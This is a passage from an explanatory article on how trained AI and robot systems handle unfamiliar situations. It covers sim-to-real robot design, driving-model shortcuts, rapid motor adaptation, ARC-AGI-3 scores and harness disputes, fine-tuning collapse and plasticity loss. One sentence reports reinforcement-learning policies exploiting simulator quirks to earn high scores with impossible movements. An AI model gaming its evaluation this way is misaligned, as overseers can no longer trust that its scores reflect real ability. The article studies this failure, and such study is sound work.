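| Difficulty | Designs built | Crossed the real obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
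| Level 1 | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| Level 2 | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| Level 3 | 19 | 8 (42%) |

Some press coverage, such as the Russian report *ИИ спроектировал роботов для реальной полосы препятствий*, applied the 66 per cent figure to all 135 robots the researchers built during the project, including those they used to correct the simulator and those that agents redesigned after a failure.

The rise from 0 to 66 per cent doesn't measure the simulator's improvement exactly, because the two figures come from different designs. The corrected simulator predicted the outcome of 9 out of 10 filmed runs that the agent had set aside for checking, yet a third of the designs that passed in simulation failed in the physical world. Selection can explain much of the difference. An agent keeps revising until a design passes, so a design that passes only because of a simulator error also ends the search.

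Suppose the simulator passes every design that works and wrongly passes 5 per cent of those that don't. If 10 per cent of the designs an agent tries would work, then 69 per cent of the designs that pass will work. On a harder obstacle, where only 2 per cent would work, the figure drops to 29 per cent, even though the simulator classifies about 95 per cent of designs correctly in both cases. This may partly explain the lower success rate at level 3, along with the smaller margin for error on harder obstacles.

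Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness because it also searches for whatever scores well in the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* notes that trained policies tend to exploit a simulator's quirks to produce movements impossible in reality. The 66 per cent figure isn't an estimate for trained policies. A policy with sensors could correct for a slipping wheel, although its sensors would also introduce errors that these robots didn't have.

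Nehme and colleagues sent each design that failed at the first two levels back to the agent that had made it, with video of the failure. One agent saw its robot's spoked wheels spinning against a ridge, lowered the simulated friction there from 0.39 to 0.30, and replaced the wheels with a mechanism that crossed the ridge. After one round of redesign, the share of designs that worked in reality at these levels rose from 73 to 93 per cent. Building and testing the 18 new robots took about 35 hours. The agents were fixing failures they had already watched on the same obstacle, so the 93 per cent measures how well they recovered and doesn't predict how often a new design would work.

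### Simulated cars and painted walls

In April 2026, news reports described self-driving cars that hit elephants and drove into walls painted to look like roads. The paper behind these reports tested research models in CARLA, a driving simulator, and used no physical cars. Prada (2026), in *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants*, nevertheless presented the results as a problem with today's self-driving cars.

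*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models on 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained a familiar situation and the other an altered version of it. Only the alteration can explain a consistent difference in score, so the comparison is cleaner than most hardware trials allow. On average, the models succeeded on 63 per cent of the familiar routes and 48 per cent of the altered ones. The widely reported drop of 22.8 per cent is the average of each model's relative loss.

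They then looked more closely at the four models that drove well on familiar routes. These are some of the largest drops, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines success rate with driving quality:

| Change | Model | Familiar | Altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall across the road | All four | about 100 | 0 |
| Roadworks without the cones | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Roadworks without the main warning sign | TransFuser++ | 33 | 0 |
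| Roadworks without the main warning sign | SimLingo | 76 | 56 |
| People walking in the lane ahead | SimLingo | 98 | 20 |

Most of the walls carried a photograph of a road, which could fool a camera, but this doesn't explain the whole failure. TransFuser++ drove into the wall even though it also has a laser scanner, which measures distance and isn't affected by a picture. PlanT 2.0 did too, even though it receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator.

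The shortcuts show more clearly in the roadworks tests. Without the cones, a large warning sign still blocked the lane, but PlanT 2.0 no longer steered around it. The cones had been its cue to change lanes, much like the crate in the earlier example of the robot that turned left. PlanT 2.0 also swerved to avoid a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone usually would.

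The four models' scores fell by only 7.2 per cent on average in tests where the car had to slow down or stop for something with an unfamiliar appearance, such as an animal. Two of the models responded better to deer and zebras, whose long legs look a little like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. Scores fell much further, by 53.6 per cent on average, where the car needed a kind of behaviour that was rare in its training data, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road.

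Gerstenecker and colleagues extended a rule-based driving program to handle the new situations. It succeeded on 97 per cent of the familiar routes and 95 per cent of the altered ones. The program isn't a fair competitor, because it had exact information about every object and rules written with these tests in mind, but its results confirm that nearly all of the routes could be driven safely.

These results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than they first appear, because the seven models seem to have learned mainly by imitating recorded driving. Two of them, TCP and UniAD, learned from an existing dataset of driving in CARLA. For the other five, the researchers used networks that the original developers had already trained, and they attribute some errors by TransFuser++ and HiP-AD to the demonstrations of driving in CARLA. The paper cites two reinforcement-learning systems,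 but neither is among the seven.

A policy trained by trial and error would have crashed many times while learning. It might have learned to stop for anything solid in its path, or to avoid only the obstacles in its simulator, as the Atari agents learned to handle only the traffic they had practised with. Training such a policy in CARLA and testing it on the same pairs of routes would help show which it learns.

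## Adapting during a task without retraining

If the robot in the friction example worked out from its first few steps how slippery a floor was, it could choose a suitable speed for that floor without changing its weights.

Suppose ice covers the ground in 1 per cent of training episodes, and a step slips half the time on ice but only a twentieth of the time on dry ground. By Bayes' rule, the odds of ice after $n$ slips in a row are

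$$\frac{P(\text{ice} \mid n \text{ slips})}{P(\text{dry} \mid n \text{ slips})} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.05}\right)^{n}$$

The chance of ice is 9 per cent after one slip, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. If only one training episode in 10,000 had ice, the robot would need five slips to reach 91 per cent. If none did, the starting probability would be zero, and no number of slips would raise it.

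A trained network doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so it may cope with conditions somewhat outside its training. But training rewards it only for telling apart conditions that occurred during training.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built a system that makes this kind of estimate for the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. The robot walks without vision, measuring only the position and speed of its joints, the tilt of its body and which feet are touching the ground.

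Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the simulator reveals the hidden conditions to the policy. A list of 17 numbers, $e_t$, describes the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the nearby ground. A network $\mu$ compresses the list into eight numbers, $z_t$, called the extrinsics. The base policy $\pi$ receives these along with the current state $x_t$ and its own previous action:

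$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

PPO trains both networks together for 1.2 billion steps, which takes about a day on a desktop computer. The policy learns to walk differently for different values of $z_t$.

A physical robot has no simulator to supply $e_t$. In the second phase, a third network, the adaptation module $\phi$, therefore learns to estimate the extrinsics from the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of movement:

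$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1})$$

The module can estimate $z_t$ because joints don't move exactly as the policy commands, and the discrepancy depends on the load, the motors and the ground. The simulator provides the correct $z_t$, so the module can learn from labelled examples, without any reward. During this second phase of training, the base policy walks using the module's estimates, which are bad at first, so the examples include the stumbles that bad estimates cause. DAgger similarly trains a learner on situations produced by its own mistakes. The second phase takes three hours.

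On the physical robot, the base policy chooses joint positions 100 times a second, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the weights of both stay fixed. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that took the whole history as input, but it walked unnaturally and could run only 10 times a second on the robot's computer.

In one test, the robot walked onto an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet. After about two seconds it began to slip, and the estimated extrinsics changed. Knee torque then settled slightly higher, and the gait returned to roughly its earlier rhythm. The estimate stayed at its new level while the ground remained slippery. The robot crossed the oil in 90 per cent of its runs.

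Outdoors, the robot never failed on sand, mud or tall vegetation. It crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80 per cent of trials and got down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70 per cent. The simulator had contained no stairs, sinking ground or vegetation. The samples are small, with five trials per method in the indoor tests, but the robot had not practised on real ground.

The simulated comparison is larger, with 3,000 episodes for each method:

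| Method | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Base policy given the true extrinsics | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One policy for all conditions, with no estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimating the conditions $e_t$ themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| Extrinsics tuned on 40,000 steps of practice | 41.7% |

The third row is ordinary domain randomisation, and its 11-point deficit comes from having to use one cautious gait everywhere. Estimating the conditions worked less well than estimating the extrinsics, probably because it is harder and the task doesn't require it. If a heavy load and weak motors call for the same response, the robot doesn't need to know which it has. Tuning by practice did worst because the conditions changed about once a second on average, too fast for a method that needs many trial walks.

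RMA's success rate was within 3 percentage points of that of a policy that knew the true extrinsics, so estimating them perfectly would have prevented only about a tenth of RMA's failures. In the other failures, the base policy apparently had no response that worked.

### Memory that lasts across attempts

A policy can detect slippery ground from half a second of walking, but it needs longer to find out which of several objects opens a door, because it has to try them.

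*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a wide range of tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. RL², the 2016 method from Duan and colleagues that did badly in Packer and colleagues' tests, uses a network with memory. The policy attempts each task several times and keeps its memory when the environment resets between attempts. Trying an unknown object may bring no reward in the first attempt but raise the reward in later ones, so training can reinforce useful exploration. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the policy adapts to a new task by using what it has stored in memory.

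*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) used the same approach on a much larger scale. Its agent, AdA, acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task has a goal, a landscape, some objects and a set of rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a purple cube might replace them. The environment can hide some or all of these rules from the agent.

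A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. In training, AdA had one to six trials at each task, and the tasks came from a pool of 25 billion. Picking tasks at random worked poorly because most were too easy or too hard to learn from, so the researchers used automatic methods to find tasks at the edge of AdA's ability. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which amounts to more than a century of play.

The researchers then tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks with up to 13 trials each, which take less than nine minutes. On more than 80 per cent of the tasks, its score in the last trial was higher when it had more trials. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried combinations of objects in the early trials, including some that led to a dead end. After it found the right pair, it collected the objects more directly. With eight trials, it did nearly as well as a copy whose weights the researchers had trained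 further on the test tasks.

A recurrent network, an older type of network with memory, failed to adapt in XLand. Adding attention, which lets a network look back at particular moments in its record, recovered most of a transformer's performance. This supports Packer and colleagues' suspicion that the type of network limited RL²'s performance. Larger networks, longer memories and a larger pool of training tasks also raised AdA's scores, mostly on the hardest tasks.

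AdA and a group of human players also attempted 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with more trials, and AdA's scores generally rose at least as steeply as the players' did. The players reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly each improved than of how skilled each was.

### Outside the trained range

AdA was tested on 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution as its training tasks. The most informative exception was Spacer Tool, a handmade task in which the player has to use one object to move another. People solved it but AdA didn't, and the Adaptive Agents Team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA also solved some tasks that people didn't, probably because those tasks required very precise control.

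RMA's simulated tests went slightly beyond the training ranges. For example, friction went up to 6.0 instead of 4.5, and the load up to 7 kilograms instead of 6. If the simulator sampled each property uniformly and independently, about 90% of samples had at least one property outside its training range, though seldom far outside. Kumar and colleagues don't report a success rate within the training ranges, so the effect of the wider ranges on success is unknown.

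The physical robot went much further, carrying up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate. With the adaptation module switched off, it stopped moving forward above 8 kilograms but rarely fell. When training varies a quantity, adaptation can therefore handle values well outside the training range. A 12-kilogram load requires a stronger version of the response to a 6-kilogram load, whereas Spacer Tool requires a different kind of behaviour. The stairs and mud are harder to classify because, although they were new to the robot, their effects on its joints may have resembled those of the rough and slippery ground it had trained on.

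Kumar and colleagues say that the training situations should cover those the robot will meet. Even within that range, a robot needs evidence before it can adapt, and a blind robot like theirs gets it by touching the thing that may trip it. Their robot's failures included sudden drops on the stairs and rocks that obstructed several legs at once. A camera would give it some evidence earlier.

### Games without instructions

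AdA received a description of each goal, and in RMA the goal was always to walk forward. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, a model also has to discover the goal. It plays turn-based games on a coloured grid without instructions, and has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning from the results of its actions. The games require only basic knowledge that ARC Prize expects anyone to have. About 500 members of the public took part in testing, and people can solve every game.

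The score depends on how many actions a model needs. According to The Decoder, a technology news site that described the scoring at launch, ARC Prize squares the ratio of human to model actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model needs a larger number, $a$, then

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent on that level, and one that takes five times as many scores 4 per cent. ARC Prize planned to stop models at five times the human count. Blind experiments lower the score because they add actions, but reasoning between actions doesn't, however long it takes.

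The Decoder described the baseline as the second-best of ten players, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the median of the players who completed the level, which is easier to match. If the median action count were 1.5 times the second-best, switching to it would multiply an inefficient model's score by 2.25. That is far too little to explain the rise in scores since March.

### Scores on the Standard harness

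A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and returns the model's actions to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model keep notes it chooses to write, but discards the rest of the model's reasoning after each action.

Here are some of the leading scores on this harness in 2026. The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the Opus 4.8 score comes from Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

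| Date | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | All models at launch | below 1% |
| May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% |
| By early July | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |

### Scores with provider settings

The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a model's developer built for managing long tasks. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

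OpenAI argued for these settings in July, before ARC Prize reported results with them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the settings, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports an overall score of 38.3 per cent, compared with an official 7.8 per cent. The higher score is about five times the official one, but OpenAI's title reports a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

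François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings available to every customer were fair, but that a harness built for the benchmark was not. In an earlier test with Duke University, also reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 used a custom harness and scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's designers knew, but 0 per cent on one they didn't.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, at six settings for how much it reasons:

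| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each row compares runs of the same model that differ mainly in how much of its earlier work it can still use. In $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, h_t)$, the harness changes the record $h_t$ but not the weights $\theta$. A better record raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. A system can therefore score low in an unfamiliar situation because it lost what it had just learned, even though its weights were good enough to learn it.

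TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which spread widely in September and which TNW had also published. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

Later scores are higher still, but ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list, doesn't say which harness produced them. It gives 97.46 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00 for GPT-6.2 in November. It also gives GPT-6 99.95 per cent, which matches Astra's Provider Adapter result, so the newer scores may also come from that harness. Astra's 62.7 per cent is the latest score clearly labelled Standard.

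### Do the scores show that models can handle novelty?

By September, ARC-AGI-3 results were evidence that trained models can handle a task they have never practised. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, although it had no instructions and had not been given the test games in advance. In March, it was still reasonable to cite the benchmark as evidence that trained models cannot handle such tasks.

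ARC Prize's replays also give some idea of how Astra did this. It kept notes in a compact shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. In a separate test, where it could also write and run code, it played a maze game with guards. It wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what it observed. AlphaZero's designers supply the game model it searches with, whereas Astra built a model during the task and then searched with it. A policy that can do this depends much less on stored answers.

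But a game can be new while its type is familiar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. There is no direct evidence that it did. Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, provides an indirect test. Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have guessed them from what it already knew. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8.

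We would expect this pattern if training had widened the range of games Opus 5 can recognise more than it improved the model's ability to learn unfamiliar ones. Ning's test can't identify what Anthropic trained on, though, and results for Opus 5 may not apply to Astra. Leaks could also inflate scores. ARC Prize keeps its test games unpublished, but it has to send them to the companies' servers. It requires agreements that nobody will keep the data, but acknowledges that limited leakage may happen over time.

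This ability also varies greatly between models. In the October and November entries on ARC Prize's list, a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81 per cent and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42 per cent. The DeepSeek model scored 94.5 and 78.1 per cent on the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, in which a model sees examples and answers without exploring. A model that solves those puzzles well evidently won't always learn well by experiment, although a difference in harness could account for some of the gap.

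These results show that trained models can adapt to some novelty, though they may do so only by inferring which of the possibilities their training prepared them for applies. A language model's training covers far more possibilities than XLand does, and the model can combine them. The Atari agents had each seen one game and could remember only four images, so the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores doesn't suggest that a policy trained as they were would cope with stationary cars.

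ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out much of what makes unfamiliar situations difficult. ARC Prize says its games are deterministic and closed-ended, and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) repeats another site's report that users saw Astra get stuck repeating steps in long everyday tasks. These second-hand anecdotes include no failure rate, but a perfect score on short games with fixed rules wouldn't rule out such failures.

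### Actions and clock time

The games don't advance until the player acts. ARC Prize's testing policy sets no time limit per action for the models it tests, and thinking time doesn't affect the score. Open-source entries that ARC Prize agrees to verify must finish the whole run within 12 hours.

People attempted about one game every ten minutes in 90-minute sessions. ARC Prize reports that Astra's runs were about 3.66 times as fast overall with the Provider Adapter as with the Standard harness, but doesn't compare either with the human times. Astra's results therefore show that it can learn from few actions, but not that it can do so quickly. A model could think for an hour before every move and still score 100 per cent, whereas the A1 robot kept sliding on the oil while its adaptation module updated the estimate.

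## Relearning after the situation has changed

In most of RMA's simulated failures, the base policy apparently had no response that worked. A robot whose policy has no working response needs a new one, which usually means changing the policy's weights.

Relearning is in principle more of the same training, but the robot has far less experience to learn from. At 50 actions a second, it gathers 30,000 steps in ten minutes, while RMA's base policy trained on 1.2 billion. Much of the new experience may also be useless. If every attempt ends in the same fall, the returns are all alike and don't show which actions to favour. A policy that has almost stopped exploring, like the one that tries action B once in 1,000 attempts, rarely produces a success to learn from.

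### How fine-tuning can erase a skill

Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an already trained network on new data, can make a robot perform worse than before, usually because of a wrong estimate of value. Many algorithms train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts the return that will follow each action. The actor shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highest. This reduces the amount of new data needed, because the critic can learn from old experience, but the actor also learns the critic's mistakes.

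Suppose a small race car has learned in simulation that braking late earns the most reward, but its real tyres grip less than the simulated ones. On the real car, the critic still overrates late braking, so the actor does more of it. The car skids into positions that were rare in simulation, where the critic's predictions are even less accurate, and the next update makes the driving worse again. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* calls this a downward spiral and reproduces it with a simulated race car whose physics changed only mildly after training. As the car drove worse, the critic overestimated returns by more and more.

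Their remedy is to let the critic catch up before the actor moves. Let $e$ be the critic's error when the robot starts work in the new setting, and suppose each critic update shrinks the error to at most a fraction $q$ of its former size. If the actor waits for $M$ critic updates, the distortion in its own update is at most

$$\beta\, C\, q^M e$$

where $\beta$ is the actor's learning rate and $C$ measures how strongly the actor responds to errors in the critic. With $q = 0.9$, 90 per cent of the error remains after one critic update and 12 per cent after 20. A smaller $\beta$ limits the damage from whatever remains. The formula is an approximation that holds only when the critic is already fairly close to correct, so it explains the remedy better than it predicts when the remedy will work.

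The researchers tested this in more than 100 training runs on three physical robots. An arm had to grasp and lift a cube using camera images, a four-legged Go1 had to follow joystick commands, and a remote-controlled race car had to park. All three policies worked in simulation, but on hardware the arm found the cube and often failed to lift it, and the car often overshot its parking place. The Go1 was at a disadvantage partly because the researchers had deliberately limited the speeds it practised in simulation, to leave it something to learn.

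All three robots improved when the actor had a lower learning rate than the critic and updated once for every 20 critic updates, but none improved when both updated equally often at the same learning rate. Mixing old data into the early updates and gradually phasing it out also helped, as did letting the unchanged policy collect some experience before learning began. Without that initial period, the Go1 and the car lost much of their performance, though the arm learned anyway.

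After about ten minutes of training, including the time spent resetting the robot, the arm grasped the cube almost every time. That is fast, but the task was the same as in simulation, and the arm could already find the cube. A person also had to reset the robots between attempts.

### SimDist: correcting only the physics

When a robot walks onto ice, pushing off with its foot has a different effect, but its destination stays the same. In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to decide which parts of a trained system should keep learning. Their method, SimDist, trains several networks in simulation. An encoder turns camera images and sensor readings into a compact description of the situation. A dynamics model predicts how a sequence of actions would change that description, and reward and value models score the predictions.

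On the robot, a planner samples many possible action sequences and scores each one by

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k \hat r_k + \gamma^T \hat v_T$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward at step $k$ and $\hat v_T$ is the predicted value of the situation at the end of the sequence. It then combines the sequences, giving the most weight to those with the highest scores.

Levy and colleagues freeze everything except the dynamics model when the robot starts work. The frozen value model can predict returns inexactly as long as it ranks a peg near its hole above a peg on the floor, which is all the planner requires. The dynamics model learns by comparing its predictions with what happened next. Every step of every attempt, including the failed ones, provides such a comparison, so the robot can learn before it first succeeds.

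The researchers tested SimDist on two robots. A robot arm had to insert a peg and thread a leg into a tabletop, and a four-legged Go2 had to climb a Teflon-covered slope with plastic wrapped around its feet and cross thick memory foam, which the simulator didn't model. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as the best competing method. The arm also completed 1.5 to 2 times as many assemblies per minute as it had before learning. On a recorded climb excluded from the training data, the dynamics model's prediction error fell from 0.076 to 0.019, and the model predicted slips that it had missed before.

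Ordinary reinforcement learning often made the robots worse. The comparison with SimDist was somewhat uneven on the assembly tasks, because the competing reinforcement-learning methods received a reward only for finishing, while SimDist had a detailed reward model from simulation. On the walking tasks, every method used the same reward model and SimDist still did best, so the difference in rewards can't fully explain its advantage.

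When Levy and colleagues unfroze the encoder, performance collapsed because the encoder's descriptions no longer resembled those the value model had trained on. Unfreezing the value model also destroyed skills learned in simulation. But keeping it frozen can limit how much the robot improves, because the planner can't choose well between situations that the value model ranks wrongly.

SimDist also needs varied training data. Its simulated data deliberately included mistakes, recoveries and attempts by half-trained policies. In a simulated test, the arm inserted the peg in 90 per cent of attempts after training on this mixture, but in only 10 per cent after training on the same amount of data from an expert policy alone.

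### Plasticity loss

Even with plenty of data and a sound critic, a network can become worse at learning new things after long training. This is called *plasticity loss*. It differs from forgetting, in which new training overwrites an old skill, as happened in some of Xi and colleagues' pairs of language-model environments. A robot that has lost plasticity can't learn to walk on ice however long it practises, while one that forgets can no longer walk on dry ground after practising on ice.

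Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured the effect by giving a network thousands of equally difficult tasks in a row. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 images, was tested on 200 others and moved on to a new pair of categories. Because the tasks don't get harder, a falling score means the network is learning less well. The best versions labelled up to 88 per cent of test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values, and some did worse.

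For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PPO to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change, then got worse with each one after it. It failed even when friction never changed. Its average score rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode.

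The number of training steps alone doesn't predict such a collapse. ANYmal's policy trained successfully on 147 million steps, but these came from copies running in parallel, so the policy went through only 1,500 rounds of updates.

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity. Many units had died, meaning they output zero for every input. Training adjusts a unit's incoming weights based on how the resulting change in its output would affect the error, so a unit stuck at zero gets no adjustment and usually stays dead. The remaining units had become more alike, which left the network fewer distinct features to build on. The weights had also grown, which tends to slow learning. These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity, because dropout, a common training technique, increased it without making any of the three noticeably worse.

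Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, trains the network as usual but occasionally resets the units that contribute least. The algorithm keeps a running score $u_i$ for each unit:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer. A unit scores low if its output or its outgoing weights are close to zero. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the reset unit adds nothing to the network's output at first. It then protects that unit from another reset for a while. Resets are rare. In one image test, the algorithm reset about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

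Continual backpropagation prevented plasticity loss in the image tests and almost entirely prevented it in the ant tests. There, the researchers combined the method with a small penalty on large weights, because the results otherwise depended heavily on the settings. The penalty alone also helped a good deal.

A robot facing its first unexpected change may not suffer from plasticity loss, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Dohare and colleagues note that this loss is often severe over many tasks but may not occur at all over a few. It is a greater risk for a system that has to keep relearning for years, or one whose original training went on too long.

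### Later tests of the remedy

Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning in Robotics*, tested continual backpropagation on a single sudden change. A simulated ANYmal had learned to walk to a goal. After 500,000 further steps in familiar conditions, the researchers disabled one leg, moved the range of possible goals or made the floor slippery, and gave the robot 1.5 million steps to relearn. Most of their methods were "streaming" ones, which update the weights after every step and then discard the data. These are the highest success rates during relearning, averaged over five runs:

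| Method | Disabled leg | Moved goals | Slippery floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before relearning | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO, learning from batches | 41% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Streaming, with limits on update size | 97% | 66% | 37% |
| The same, with continual backpropagation | 92% | 60% | 34% |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 86% | 85% | 68% |

Continual backpropagation didn't raise peak success in any of the three situations, but it recovered first after the goals moved. In that situation and on the slippery floor, its average success over the relearning period was higher than that of the plain streaming method. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, helped more in both situations.

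Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made plasticity loss worse, but they tested a different kind of normalisation over hundreds of tasks. Vitchutripop and colleagues measured recovery from one change, so the two results are compatible.

The success rates are weak evidence of how fast a physical robot would recover. At 50 actions a second, 1.5 million steps would take more than eight hours. The paper also gives the friction coefficient of the slippery floor as −1.8, which no real floor can have. In a second set of simulated tests, a robot arm learned to push a cube to a new goal. With layer normalisation, its success rate rose from 0 to a peak of 78 per cent, then fell to about 20 per cent as learning continued. To keep the gain, someone would have to notice the peak and stop the training there.

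Other tests suggest that loss of plasticity is often not the main obstacle. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, in simulated control tasks, and attributes this to a lack of stability. In the image tests of *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (2025), a network trained with continual backpropagation remained able to learn but still forgot older tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found that a related method, which resets inactive units, kept the number of such units near zero, but in some tasks the network still lost some of the variety in how its outputs could respond to an update.

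Varied training may also limit later learning. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, trained agents on ten successive sets of tasks that involved moving around a grid and combining objects to make a target object. When each set contained 256 combinations of layout and recipe, the success rate at the end of a set rose from 69 per cent on the first to 94 per cent on the tenth. With 65,536 combinations, the agents started each new set at about the level they had reached on the previous one, but then barely improved. Their success rate was 79 per cent at the end of the third set and 81 per cent at the end of the tenth.

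The larger sets are harder to memorise, which could account for some of the difference. But by the end, the agents with 65,536 combinations scored 93 per cent on the first set, which they hadn't practised since the beginning. They were still learning what all the sets had in common, while fitting each new set less closely. Continual backpropagation, a larger network and continued practice on old tasks each failed to fix this. The agents were all small by current standards, and Seth and colleagues leave open whether very large models behave the same way.

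The most common way to avoid these problems, according to Dohare and colleagues, is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. This may cost millions of dollars for a large language model, but it can be quick for a walking robot. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid from scratch in 15 minutes. The new policy will help only if the simulator includes whatever changed. Lowering a friction value takes a moment once someone has measured the floor, but if a leg has bent in a way that nobody has seen, someone first has to work out what happened.

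### A repertoire of gaits

When the six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) is damaged, it looks for a gait that still works among about 13,000 that a program prepared in simulation. It doesn't need to diagnose the damage or retrain a network.

The program grouped gaits by how much of the time each of the six legs touched the ground. Each leg had five possible values, from never to always, giving $5^6 = 15{,}625$ patterns. The program then simulated millions of gaits and kept the fastest one it found for each pattern. A gait that hardly uses the middle left leg may be slower than the best gait overall, but it stays in the repertoire because it is compared only with gaits that use the legs in the same way. Ordinary training for speed would have discarded it, just as the policy in the two-action example stopped taking action B.

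When the robot detects that it has slowed down, it picks a promising gait, walks for a few seconds and measures its speed with an onboard camera. It then revises the predicted speed of that gait and of similar ones. If a gait that relies on the middle left leg fails, the robot also lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg, so one trial can rule out many gaits. The search ends when the robot finds a gait faster than 90 per cent of the best speed it still predicts for any gait. If that prediction is 0.24 metres per second, for example, the robot accepts any gait faster than 0.216.

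Cully and colleagues ran 240 trials of the full procedure on the physical robot. The table gives median speeds in metres per second, beside those of a standard hand-designed gait in the same condition:

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
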